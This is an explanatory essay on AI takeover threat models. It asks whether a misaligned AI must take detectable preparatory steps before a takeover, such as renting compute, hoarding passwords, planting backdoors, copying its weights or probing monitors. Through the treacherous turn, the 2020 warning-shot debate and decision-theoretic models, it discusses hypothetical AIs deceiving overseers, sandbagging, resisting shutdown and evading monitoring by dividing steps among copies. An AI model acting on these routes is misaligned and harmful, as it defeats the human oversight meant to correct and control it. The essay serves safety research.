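# Preparatory steps as warning signs of an AI takeover attempt

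## What a takeover without warning means, and what counts as preparation

An AI takeover attempt is an effort by an AI system to durably escape human control and gain decisive power. The concern is usually about a misaligned system, one disposed to act in ways that conflict with its developers' or users' intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) covers the subject under the broader heading of loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree widely. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

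A well-known objection to relying on monitoring to catch a takeover attempt is that a capable, misaligned AI would give no sign of one until it could no longer lose.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this objection its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines decades in which automated cars and weapons have fewer accidents as they get smarter, so the public comes to believe that smarter means safer. A research group then tests a promising general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it from affecting the outside world. The AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. The researchers let it out, and the pattern seen in weaker systems no longer holds. Bostrom called this reversal the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, then betrays humans "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough to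 succeed.

As long as people can retrain a system or switch it off, they will do so at any sign of goals they dislike. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore describes revealing such goals early as self-defeating. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, adds that a weak agent has reason to trade for things it could take if it were strong.

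Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* offers human parallels. King Lear's daughters flatter him until he has given up his kingdom. Volkswagen programmed engines to run their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators could expose Volkswagen because they could test the cars on real roads and could understand the cheating device. Neither method carries over easily to AI, because nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to disempower humanity to see what it does, and the inside of a modern AI model is hard to read.

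Bostrom's definition describes a pattern of behaviour and leaves the motive open, so it covers both planned and unplanned turns. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) distinguishes a "strategic betrayal" version, in which the AI deliberately feigns good intentions until it no longer needs to. Bostrom also describes an unplanned turn. An AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time it does this by being useful and pleasant. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Even a perfect search before that discovery would have found no preparation, because the AI had no plan. If the AI is already strong enough to win when it makes the discovery, there may never be any preparation to find.

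One early attempt to get training to produce such behaviour unprompted failed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, describes simple simulated environments in which a signal or a second agent stood in for the human observer and the rewards favoured betrayal. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, never produced a turn there. The same team easily planted turn-like behaviour by tampering with the training data or by training agents to imitate examples of it. Because the environments were so simple, the negative result is weak evidence about models able to reason about who is watching them. The planted cases show that a trained system can carry such a policy, but not that one would acquire it unprompted.

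### Why the first visible betrayal might be the last

Some writers go further and conclude from the treacherous turn that small betrayals will not precede the large one. The simplest version of this argument concerns an agent with an all-or-nothing payoff, also called binary utility. Such an agent would get nearly all the value it can from a successful takeover and almost none from any lesser gain.

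A little arithmetic shows the force of it. Let a takeover be worth 1 to the agent, and let a stolen sum of money, spent on its own ends, be worth ε. If the agent behaves, it has a chance p of taking over later. If it steals first, it gains ε, but with probability q somebody catches it and the later chance is gone. Theft then pays only when

ε > q × p.

If ε is one millionth and p is one half, theft is worthwhile only if the risk of being caught is below two in a million. Few thefts are that safe, so the agent does not steal. Its first openly disloyal act is the takeover itself, and by then it is too late to react. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), states the same conclusion: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots."

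This argument can work even if the goal isn't strictly binary. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI whose utility rises linearly with the resources it controls and which sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from rebelling, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe. Anything it could steal from a company's bank account is negligible by comparison. But for an agent with modest wants, ε is no longer tiny, and petty theft can be worth some risk.

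The arithmetic also assumes that p will not fall while the agent waits, but it might. Developers retrain and replace models often, and *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that a model would make a clumsy early attempt if it expected to lose its present goals before it was strong enough. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* likewise allows that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success if it expects more powerful AIs later. Failed takeovers like these would certainly alert people, but the AI would have launched them because waiting looked worse. They do not show that an agent content to wait would commit small betrayals in the meantime.

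A larger gap is that the inequality includes only what the agent gains directly from a disloyal act, ε, and omits acts that gain it nothing now but raise p. A password, for example, may be very useful to an agent that cares only about takeover, even though that agent has no use for a small theft.

### Defection, warning and preparation

Suppose a jeweller's employee plans to empty the safe one night and leave the country. For months beforehand, she copies keys and notes when the guard takes his break. Copying each key is a preparatory step, meaning an act that is valuable to the agent because it makes later success more likely. If she also stole a ring from the display case and wore it to work, that would be a partial defection, an openly disloyal act, short of the main one, that shows the agent's aims. She has good reason not to take the ring, since its absence could ruin her chance of emptying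 the safe. During the weeks when she makes no preparations and just works her shifts, she is lying low.

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that shows people a danger before it becomes irreversible. In the shop, it might be a bungled break-in, after which the owner changes the locks. Definitions vary widely. *Warning shot*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference wiki, uses the term only for a global catastrophe that reduces the risk of a worse one by making people more concerned. The entry calls any event that raises concern a "warning sign" and a sign that makes the danger common knowledge a "fire alarm", but acknowledges that people use all three terms interchangeably. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* uses a much less demanding definition, a public display of misalignment that does not end in ruin. One reader thought a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and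 the model-hosting company Hugging Face met this definition.

A ring on the wrong person's finger is fairly clear evidence of theft, but a copied key is harder to interpret, because a colleague who copies one to replace a worn original does exactly what the employee did. An act is preparatory because of its purpose, which an observer cannot see. An act can also be both defection and preparation, as when the employee sells the ring to pay for a getaway car or an AI steals money to rent computers.

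### Four classes of preparatory step

Acquiring resources is the most straightforward kind of preparation. For an AI, the resources that matter are money and compute, meaning the chips, software and data centres on which AI systems run. Suppose a company's cloud account is managed by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human oversight. The agent rents more servers than the work requires, charges them to a project that nobody checks, and keeps them ready. The same charge might appear on the bill because an over-cautious engineer rented spare servers.

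Gaining access includes obtaining passwords, accounts and authority to act. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's access, meaning the channels through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, meaning the actions it has authority to take. An agent could try to widen either. For example, an agent fixing a software fault might find an administrator's password in a settings file and store it for later, or it might write a backdoor (a hidden way in) into the code it hands over.

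Copying weights has no close human counterpart. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they largely determine what output it produces from a given input. Anybody with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model, even after the original is switched off. An agent that uploaded its own weights to a rented server outside its developer's network would therefore be much harder for the developer to stop. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, uses the related but wider idea of a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. By that definition, a rogue deployment could start on the developer's own machines without any weights leaving them.

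Computer-security specialists would recognise learning how monitors respond as reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target before an attack. For example, an agent might open a file unrelated to its task and see no response, then open a more sensitive one and trigger an alert to a supervisor. It would then know something about what triggers an alert, and each act alone could pass for carelessness. Such probing differs from situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test. A model may infer that it is in a test from the wording of its instructions, without doing anything an observer could log.

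Some useful preparation falls outside these four classes. Carlsmith uses "early undermining" for what a scheming AI does, beyond performing well in training, to help a future takeover while it is still under human control. Carlsmith's examples include backdoors, which belong with access, but also sabotaging AI safety research and sandbagging, which is deliberately underperforming on tests. Those last two weaken the people who might stop the AI, without giving it more resources or access.

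### Necessity, traces and interpretation

Signs of preparation might supply the warning that a patient agent withholds. Whether they do depends on three things that are easily confused, and a favourable answer on one doesn't imply a favourable answer on the others. For example, a step may be unavoidable but leave no visible trace, while a step that leaves an obvious record may be unnecessary.

An AI's need to prepare for a takeover depends on what access its owners have given it, just as an employee who already holds every key has no need to copy one. An agent with broad permissions over a cloud platform starts much closer to being able to copy itself than a customer-service chatbot does. Carlsmith treats early undermining as optional. A scheming model has to keep checking whether it has a good opportunity to act, but it could otherwise just do good work. Carlsmith thinks this caution could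 backfire, because a model that behaves exactly as people want until an unmistakable opportunity appears may contribute so much to safety and security in the meantime that the opportunity never arrives. Writers on AI risk disagree about how often a takeover could happen without preparation.

Preparatory steps differ in how much of a trace they leave. Renting servers produces a bill, and moving a large model's weights means sending a very large file over a network. But a model that works out a monitor's habits from documents it reads in its normal work adds nothing unusual to the record. Concealment also takes effort. Carlsmith notes that an undermining model would need excuses and would have to keep its cover stories consistent under scrutiny. A trace is useful only if a system records it and the agent can't reach the record. Detection therefore depends on what the agent can access, since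 an agent that controls the logs can delete the evidence.

People may misread the traces that preparation leaves. Intelligence analysts use "indicator" for a sign they decide in advance to watch for, and "indication" for evidence that it has occurred. If a large data transfer at night is an indicator of weight theft, then a transfer last night is an indication, though it may well be a scheduled backup. How seriously to take an indication depends partly on the base rate, which is how common real preparation is, and partly on the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that catching an AI in an egregious act would be warning enough, because the act would show both ability and misalignment. It predicts that an AI occasionally writing insecure code would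 be a much weaker warning, because insecure code looks just like ordinary error.

Even if one analyst reads a warning sign correctly, it may not lead to a response. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post on the same forum, an event changes policy only if it meets a demanding set of conditions. For example, it must come early enough, and people must notice it and attribute it to AI. A series of small events can go unnoticed because people get used to them. *Will there be warning shots?* similarly complains that the public showed little concern about the signs already on record. AI models have tried to escape from the servers that held them, though only some of the time and in contrived laboratory settings.

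## Whether an agent that defects once must prepare first

An agent with an all-or-nothing payoff has reason to betray people openly only once, in the takeover attempt itself. It may still be unable to go straight from good behaviour to the attempt. The argument that it must prepare first has three premises:

1. A takeover requires means that the agent does not yet have.
2. The agent can get those means only by acting.
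3. Acts in the world leave traces that people could detect before the attempt.

If all three premises are true of an agent, its preparation will leave evidence even if it never partially defects. The premises apply to one agent at one time, so they can be true of a model in March and false in June, after its developer has given it control of the company's servers.

### Why almost any goal calls for money, access and copies

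Arguments for the first two premises usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless designed with great care, a robot built only to play chess would resist shutdown, break into other machines, copy itself and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would seek power only as a means to playing chess, since it cannot play while switched off and could play better with more computers.

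Bostrom named the thesis and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His list of widely useful aims includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He also cautioned that we can know an agent will want resources without knowing how it will get them, and that a very capable agent may find ways people have not thought of. A list of warning signs may therefore miss some of the steps such an agent would take.

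Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible total, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The power of a state s is then a measure of how well an agent can do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

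POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, V\*(s) is the highest total reward an agent can earn starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the agent weights future rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. Subtracting R(s) removes the current reward, and the fraction turns the rest into an average per step.

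A small example shows where the theorem comes from. Suppose an agent stands at a junction. One path leads to shutdown, where it stays for good. The other leads to a room with three doors, each opening onto a different state in which it can stay for good. If γ is close to 1, the agent's return depends almost entirely on where it ends up. Assign four different rewards to the four end states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, so an optimal agent goes to the room with three doors in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues generalise this counting argument. If one choice offers a copy of everything another offers, plus something more, then the choice with more options is optimal under at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards.

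The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally, that it can see which state it is in, and that the environment has the required symmetry. "Tend" in the title refers to a count over shuffled rewards, and training does not pick a model's goals by shuffling. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, has similarly pointed out that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to doubt that a car fresh from the factory works. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, but they still count over possible settings of the agent and do not show which settings training would find. Turner has since warned against using the original theorem to forecast what trained models will do.

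The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2023) applies decision theory to agents with randomly chosen desires and reaches a weaker result. Gallow found that such agents lean towards preserving their desires and towards choices that leave them more options later, but he found no general lean towards acquiring resources or staying in existence.

Most of these objections concern whether a trained model would want to take over. The argument for preparation assumes an agent that already wants to, and such an agent would almost certainly find money, passwords and spare copies of itself useful. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how many randomly chosen goals would make those things useful.

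Instrumental convergence gives much less support to the claim that the agent lacks these things. Whether it lacks them depends on its circumstances, which people could check by listing its accounts and permissions. The three-door example also has nobody watching the agent. If somebody shut down every agent that turned towards the room with the doors, turning that way would no longer be the best choice. A real agent would have to weigh the benefit of each step against the risk that the step would reveal its intentions.

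### Preparation that is missing or looks innocent

People might simply hand an agent the means to take over. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex by rewarding it for success on a wide variety of tasks, with humans judging much of the work. In the laboratory, Alex passes every safety test, although it deceives its evaluators whenever that earns a higher score. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on science and technology, and they change the world so quickly that people lose track of the copies' day-to-day work. Alex attempts a takeover only when it expects to succeed.

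Alex lacks the means for a takeover at the start of this story and has most of them by the end because Magma supplies them. The second premise therefore fails, since Alex only has to do its job. Purchase orders and server contracts would record the whole process, but they would look like those of a successful research company.

Cotra deliberately assumes that Magma races ahead with only the most obvious precautions, and thinks abilities will more likely grow over many years, with no clear line between training and deployment. Even in the faster scenario, the handover is incomplete. People can presumably still cancel a password or cut the power, and Alex has to defend itself against any attempt to regain control. Ordinary deployment might therefore give Alex everything it needs for a takeover except protection against shutdown. An attempt to gain that protection could be hard to distinguish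 from the takeover itself, which would leave very little time between the first suspicious act and the takeover's completion.

Magma might also catch and stop an attempt by Alex to seize control. The attempt would be Magma's best evidence of the danger, but the easiest response would be to give it a large negative reward and carry on training. Cotra expects that response to make Alex more patient and calculating, so further warning signs would be harder to see.

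Planning can take place entirely in thought. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer who reads it may find a plan there. But a model can also do some of its reasoning in internal calculations that produce no text, so the third premise can fail completely for planning. A plan is seldom enough without the means to carry it out. The exception is a takeover for which the model lacks only knowledge. For example, a model assigned to review security software may notice a flaw during an honest review and not report it. An outside observer cannot tell whether the model concealed the flaw or missed it.

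Copies of a model can divide the preparation among themselves. One reads a settings file, another makes a large download to see whether anybody objects, and another rents a server, so each log contains at most a small oddity. *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger's 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, gives reasons to expect the most advanced AIs to be very similar. Training such a model will cost far more than running it, so its developer can afford many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the model than to train their own, and rivals who do train their own will probably stick to the method that worked. Hubinger expects AIs that share a structure, and perhaps nearly all their weights, to cooperate easily.

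Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and one of Turner's co-authors, objected in the comments that humans are also built very much alike and still fail to coordinate. Shah added that even identical systems can conflict if each wants something for itself.

Dividing the work also creates more chances of detection. If each of 1,000 copies takes one small step with an independent 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. But the chances would not be independent for near-identical copies, because a trick that hides one copy from a monitor, or a habit that exposes it, will probably do the same for the rest. An alarm about any copy is also evidence about all of them.

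An earlier model may have already done the preparation. Hubinger points out that a deceptive model that helps build its successor can influence the successor to have the same misaligned goals. It might also leave behind a hidden account for the successor to use. The successor would then start with access it never had to acquire, and the only traces would be in the earlier model's logs.

A person can produce the same result by accident, for example when an engineer in a hurry gives an agent an administrator's account and forgets to take it back. This is not a preparatory step, because nobody meant it to help a takeover, and a search for suspicious behaviour would miss it. A regular review of what every agent can do would find the account, regardless of who created it or why.

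Finally, an AI might get what it needs slowly and lawfully. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes an AI that does not age and so has little reason to hurry. It earns trust by being useful, and people build it into telephone networks, power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains. After some decades they can no longer manage without it, and resistance would achieve almost nothing. This AI acts constantly and leaves many records, but they all show useful work that its customers were happy with. The third premise therefore holds only in a weak sense, since people could detect all the acts but would have no particular reason to see a threat in them.

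A plan of this length also requires the AI, or at least its goals, to last for decades, and developers replace their models far more often than that. Hubinger offers a possible way around this, which is that a model loses little if its successor has much the same goals. Shah asked why misaligned models should all have the same goals. Hubinger replied that exact copies obviously would, that further training probably leaves most existing goals in place, and that similar training methods tend to produce similar mistakes. If that is wrong, a patient AI risks losing everything each time its developer releases a new version. People can also respond to dependence on an AI without proving that it has bad intentions. For example, a government can require hospitals to keep working without their AI system for a week.

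Preparation may happen too quickly for anyone to respond. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the If Anyone Builds It site, describes an AI that hides its intentions until it can escape. By the time its operators notice, it may have code running elsewhere on the internet, have found refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or have worked out how to run smaller versions of itself on stolen computers. These are all recognisable acts of preparation and would leave traces, but perhaps only a few hours before they became irreversible. A smaller version would also be a smaller file to move, so there would be no large data transfer, which is one of the more conspicuous signs of weight theft.

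The same page contains a complaint that companies did not take their models offline when they saw the AIs planning to steal their own weights, even though these signs appeared in time. The companies reasoned that the AI was too incompetent to have succeeded, or that the artificial test had caused the behaviour. The incompetence excuse is a particular problem for anyone relying on preparation as a warning sign. An agent prepares before it is able to win, so at that moment it will nearly always be true that it could not have won.

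The plausibility of the three premises depends largely on how capable the AI is compared with the people and systems around it. If it can take over only by breaking into a few data centres, or only by deceiving a few officials, people know what to watch. If it has dozens of easy routes, it can choose the one that needs the least preparation. The premises are therefore most plausible for AIs that are dangerous but still some way from being able to take over easily.

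### The 2020 exchange over warning shots

Hubinger also concluded from the similarity of future AIs that a warning shot is unlikely for deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue its own later. On this account, a deceptive AI would reveal itself early only if it feared losing its chance, for instance if another AI might move first or a model with different goals was about to replace it. AIs with shared goals would not have this fear. They could wait for the best moment and all defect at once, and people would probably be unable to recover.

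Shah replied that this story requires a discontinuity, a sudden jump in ability. The AIs as a group would have to go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated betrayal, with nothing in between. Shah listed five ways in which a warning could come sooner:

- An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something that makes the danger in later systems obvious.
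- A misaligned AI tries a deceptive plan and bungles it.
- A competent one tries a long shot because it is about to be replaced.
- A person demonstrates convincingly that an AI is misaligned.
- Another AI demonstrates it.

Shah thought that similarity among AIs makes only the last of these less likely. Hubinger thought it also makes a bungled plan less likely, because a coordinated defection is harder to mess up, and a desperate one less likely, because the AI's replacement would probably have similar goals.

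Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, then offered a way to reach Hubinger's conclusion without any jump. He distinguished three competences that could all improve smoothly: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is currently able to take over. If an AI becomes good at deceiving people and judging whether it can take over before it is able to do so, it will not try until it is likely to win, and its first attempt will succeed.

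Suppose AIs learn to deceive reliably in year 4, to judge their chances in year 6 and to take over in year 10. From year 6 onwards, none of them makes a premature attempt. Before then, an AI might badly overrate itself and fail, though its attempt could be so feeble that people would take it for a malfunction. This result depends entirely on the order of the dates. If AIs didn't learn to judge their chances until year 12, failed attempts would be quite likely.

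Variety among AIs makes failure more likely too. If many different systems each estimate their own chances, the first to act will tend to be the one with the most inflated estimate. Identical copies would share one estimate, so there would be no overconfident member to expose the rest. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that the old expectation of no warning has weakened, partly because developers keep changing models' weights and partly because AI abilities have turned out to be jagged, meaning very strong in some areas and poor in others. A model could well be brilliant at finding software flaws and hopeless at judging whether it would win a conflict with humanity. Jaggedness doesn't guarantee that the first skill will develop before the second, but it makes it unsafe to assume the order that Kokotajlo described.

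Shah was less interested in failed takeovers than in successful deception on a smaller scale. If an AI tricked a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money, for example, that would be warning enough. Kokotajlo answered that the AI would gain little, because the executive would try to get the money back or at least have the AI shut down. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that spent the money on lobbying for legal personhood, or on building a copy of itself in North Korea, where the executive could not reach it. Or the AI might have a short-term goal that it could reach before the executive noticed, and not care about being shut down afterwards. A theft for a short-term goal would not be preparation for anything further. But legal personhood or a copy in North Korea would help to put the AI beyond human control, so a theft to fund either would be a preparatory step as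 well as a defection. Neither disputant pointed this out.

Shah objected that the same reasoning would prove that no human deceives another until able to take over the world, yet humans deceive each other all the time, and everybody knows it. Kokotajlo replied that people live in a world with many different agents and no sudden winner, unlike most of the AI futures Kokotajlo considered likely. Shah doubted the contrast because all humans share an evolutionary origin and grow up in fairly similar conditions, while developers would train AIs for very different tasks.

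The dispute was partly over what counts as a warning shot. Kokotajlo defined a strong warning shot as a failed attempt by an AI to take over the world, and a weak one as anything less. Kokotajlo expected various weak warning shots but thought they would make institutions only moderately more careful. Hubinger counted only cases where a deployed model causes obvious harm in the real world, which excludes deception that researchers discover in a laboratory. Shah would include laboratory findings if they could persuade experts, and expected even weak warning shots to make people much more cautious, assuming they weren't already very cautious.

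At Kokotajlo's request, Shah put numbers on a range of cases.

| Warning shot | Shah's example | Credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor: some damage, mostly to reputation and trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its user would disapprove | 95% |
| Moderate: comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major: a lot of damage and huge news | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
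| Strong: a failed takeover attempt | An AI tries and fails to release a pandemic that would kill everyone | 20% |

Shah gave these credences assuming no discontinuity and, for each level, that people would not yet have solved the problem in practice by the time AIs capable of deliberately causing that much damage were doing a significant amount of work. The figure for failed takeovers excludes attempts that only other AIs stop, because humans would by then have lost meaningful control. Shah described the 20% as little more than a refusal to rule the possibility out, and found some of the specific examples for the other levels implausible.

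The numbers cover every kind of misaligned AI, including those with small ambitions and poor self-control. An embezzling AI would show that AIs can be disloyal, but an all-or-nothing agent could still behave well. Shah could therefore be right about the world as a whole even if Kokotajlo is right about the most dangerous agent in it. Shah does not have to deny any of the three premises, because on this view the warning comes from less patient AIs, whether or not the patient one prepares.

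### What mutineers have to do first

Kokotajlo's best example was a mutiny. A ship's captain who suspects the crew will probably get no warning shot, because the mutineers are clever enough to keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. This is true even though no sailor suddenly becomes more able or more treacherous. Shah accepted that the case resembled a world with no failed AI takeover attempts, but did not think this mattered much for predicting the future.

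Neither of them asked how the mutineers become strong enough. In Kokotajlo's description, they wait until morale is low, the crew dislikes the captain, and enough sailors know that others feel as they do. A harsh captain may bring about the first two without any help from the mutineers. The third usually requires a mutineer to sound out the others, perhaps with a joke about the food that could pass for ordinary grumbling, and any of them might tell the captain. If each sailor approached has a 2% chance of informing, and the chances are independent, then approaching thirty carries a 45% risk of exposure (1 − 0.98^30). Plotters in real coups face the same difficulty.

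The mutineers thus avoid partial defection, since stealing a barrel of rum could ruin their chance of taking the ship, but they still have to prepare. Kokotajlo's argument is compatible with all three premises. It gives a reason not to expect a failed mutiny before a successful one, but leaves open whether an attentive captain would hear about the successful one beforehand.

Unlike the sailors, Hubinger's near-identical AIs don't need to ask each other about joining and risk approaching an informer, because a copy that wants to take over can infer that the others want the same. The second premise therefore fails, at least for recruitment. The copies still have to agree on when to act. They might do so without communicating if each would independently choose the same public event as its signal, but a plan that has to change at short notice would need messages, which people could intercept.

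Even if all the copies of an AI cooperate, they must still obtain any weapons, money or access to machines that they need and don't already have. If they also need help from another developer's AI, they face the same risk as mutineers recruiting a crew, since that AI may have different goals and good reason to report the approach.

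## When preparation is worth the risk of being caught

An all-or-nothing payoff has only two values, but a preparatory step can raise an agent's chance of getting that payoff by any amount. If a takeover is again worth 1, a password that raises the agent's chance of success from 30% to 35% is worth 0.05 to it. That is 50,000 times as much as the theft worth one millionth that such an agent would pass up.

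The agent still has to consider who might notice. Suppose its odds are s now and would be s′ after some step, and monitors have a probability d of catching that step and ending its plans. The step pays only when

(1 − d) × s′ > s.

Getting the password is worth any risk of detection below about 14% to the agent. It might therefore accept a one-in-ten risk of being caught to get the password, even if it would refuse a two-in-a-million risk for money.

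An AI that can already win 99% of the time has at most one percentage point to gain by preparing, so it should accept almost no risk of being caught doing so. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that AIs will be in this kind of position, able to take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, an AI's choice becomes much more complicated.

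### Preparing, striking or lying low

The following example uses invented numbers, chosen only to show how the choice works. A successful takeover is worth 1 to the agent, and failure or discovery is worth 0. It has three options:

- Strike at once, with a 0.05 chance of success.
- Take five preparatory steps and then strike, with a 0.9 chance of success. Monitors catch each step with probability d, independently of the others, and a single catch ends the plan.
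- Lie low, which is worth w. This is the chance that the agent gets what it wants later without doing anything suspicious now, for instance because its developer gives it more access or because a later model with the same goals takes over.

Preparing is worth 0.9 × (1 − d)^5, where d is the chance of being caught at each step, since the agent must complete all five steps unnoticed. At d = 0.1, that is about 0.53. The table compares a patient agent, for which lying low is worth 0.3, with one that expects its developer to replace it soon, for which lying low is worth 0.02.

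| Detection risk per step (d) | Chance of at least one catch | Value of preparing | Agent with w = 0.3 | Agent with w = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 41% | 0.53 | Prepares | Prepares |
| 0.3 | 83% | 0.15 | Lies low | Prepares |
| 0.5 | 97% | 0.03 | Lies low | Strikes unprepared |

The patient agent stops preparing once d passes about 0.20. The other agent continues until d reaches about 0.44, because it has little to lose. Above about 0.44, it strikes without preparing, which fails 95% of the time.

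Strong monitoring can therefore make the agent either lie low or attempt a takeover prematurely, depending on w. The agent will lie low if doing so is worth more to it than an immediate strike, and rush if it is worth less.

The change can be abrupt. At d = 0.19, monitors would catch the patient agent's preparations about 65% of the time. At d = 0.21, they would catch nothing because the agent has stopped preparing, and its log would look the same as a harmless model's. The better monitor has still helped, since the agent's chance of getting what it wants is now 0.3 and could have been as high as 0.9. But further improvement would not reduce that chance, because the agent can get 0.3 without preparing, however good the monitoring becomes.

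To reduce the danger further, people would have to reduce w itself, perhaps by refusing to give the model more access over time. If they pushed w below 0.05, the silent agent would gamble instead. It would win one time in twenty, and the other nineteen times people would get about as clear a warning as possible. That might be a good trade, but it involves provoking a real takeover attempt.

The example crudely treats the five steps as a package. Suppose each step instead adds 17 percentage points, so the agent's chance of success rises from 5% to 22%, 39%, 56%, 73% and 90%. This hardly changes the point at which the patient agent stops preparing, but the impatient agent no longer jumps from full preparation to none. At d = 0.5, its best plan is to take one step and strike immediately, because the first step more than quadruples its chance of success, while the fifth improves it by less than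 a quarter. Heavy monitoring of an impatient agent may therefore leave very little preparation to find, and very little time between finding it and the attempt.

The agent acts on its own estimate of d, which may be wrong. If it believes that d is 0.1 when the true figure is 0.5, it will prepare, and monitors will almost certainly catch it. If it overestimates d instead, a weak monitor will deter it as well as a strong one. Developers who mainly want to deter preparation should therefore advertise their monitoring, while those who mainly want to discover a disloyal model should keep some of it secret.

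### A formal model of confrontation

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks a similar question about a different sort of agent, which earns one unit of reward at every time step for as long as it runs. While it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p at each step. It can instead confront them, giving up the current step's reward and taking a one-off penalty C. After that, nobody can shut it down, so it runs forever. The discount factor γ again sets how much the agent cares about later rewards.

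Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and confronting is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The agent therefore gains by confronting whenever C is below the threshold

C\* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

In Saklakov's main example, γ is 0.99 and p is 0.01. The first term is 99 and the second is about 50.25, so C\* is about 48.75. An agent this patient would sacrifice nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% risk of shutdown per step. An agent with γ at 0.9 and p at 0.1 would sacrifice fewer than four. An agent with γ at 0.5 would not confront anyone even if the risk of shutdown were 50% per step and it had to give up only the current step's reward, because it cares too little about the future.

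A higher risk of shutdown makes confrontation more attractive. If p rises from 1% to 5% in the main example, the formula gives a C\* of about 82. A high value of Saklakov's p has much the same effect as a low w in the five-step example, because in both cases an agent that expects to lose its position soon has less reason to behave.

The formula leaves out preparation, though. Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds and that the agent always loses the same amount by fighting, so it gains nothing by waiting and only has to decide whether to fight now or never. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if an agent could improve its chances or reduce its losses over time. An AI that needs a password before it can act is in that situation.

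The main example leaves out the chance of failure. Suppose confrontation itself causes no losses but succeeds only with probability s, and failure means shutdown. Confronting is worth 99 × s and cooperating is worth 50.25, so the agent should not confront until s exceeds about 51%. With a 5% chance of success, it would keep working and have good reason to look for ways to raise that chance.

Saklakov also treats the problem as a game between the AI and a human authority. If the AI loses nothing by confronting the authority, there is no stable peace, because people who foresee the betrayal will shut the AI down first. This result holds only if each side knows the other's incentives. People who knew the AI's incentives would not need warning signs, and Saklakov argues in the same paper that working out a complex AI's incentives may be computationally intractable.

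### Models that expect their developers to replace them

It is hard to say how much an AI could gain by lying low, but some considerations are clear. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, concerns misaligned AIs with less than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Such a model should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. It can then get what it wants only if a successor willing to advance its goals takes over or prepares the way for a later model to do so.

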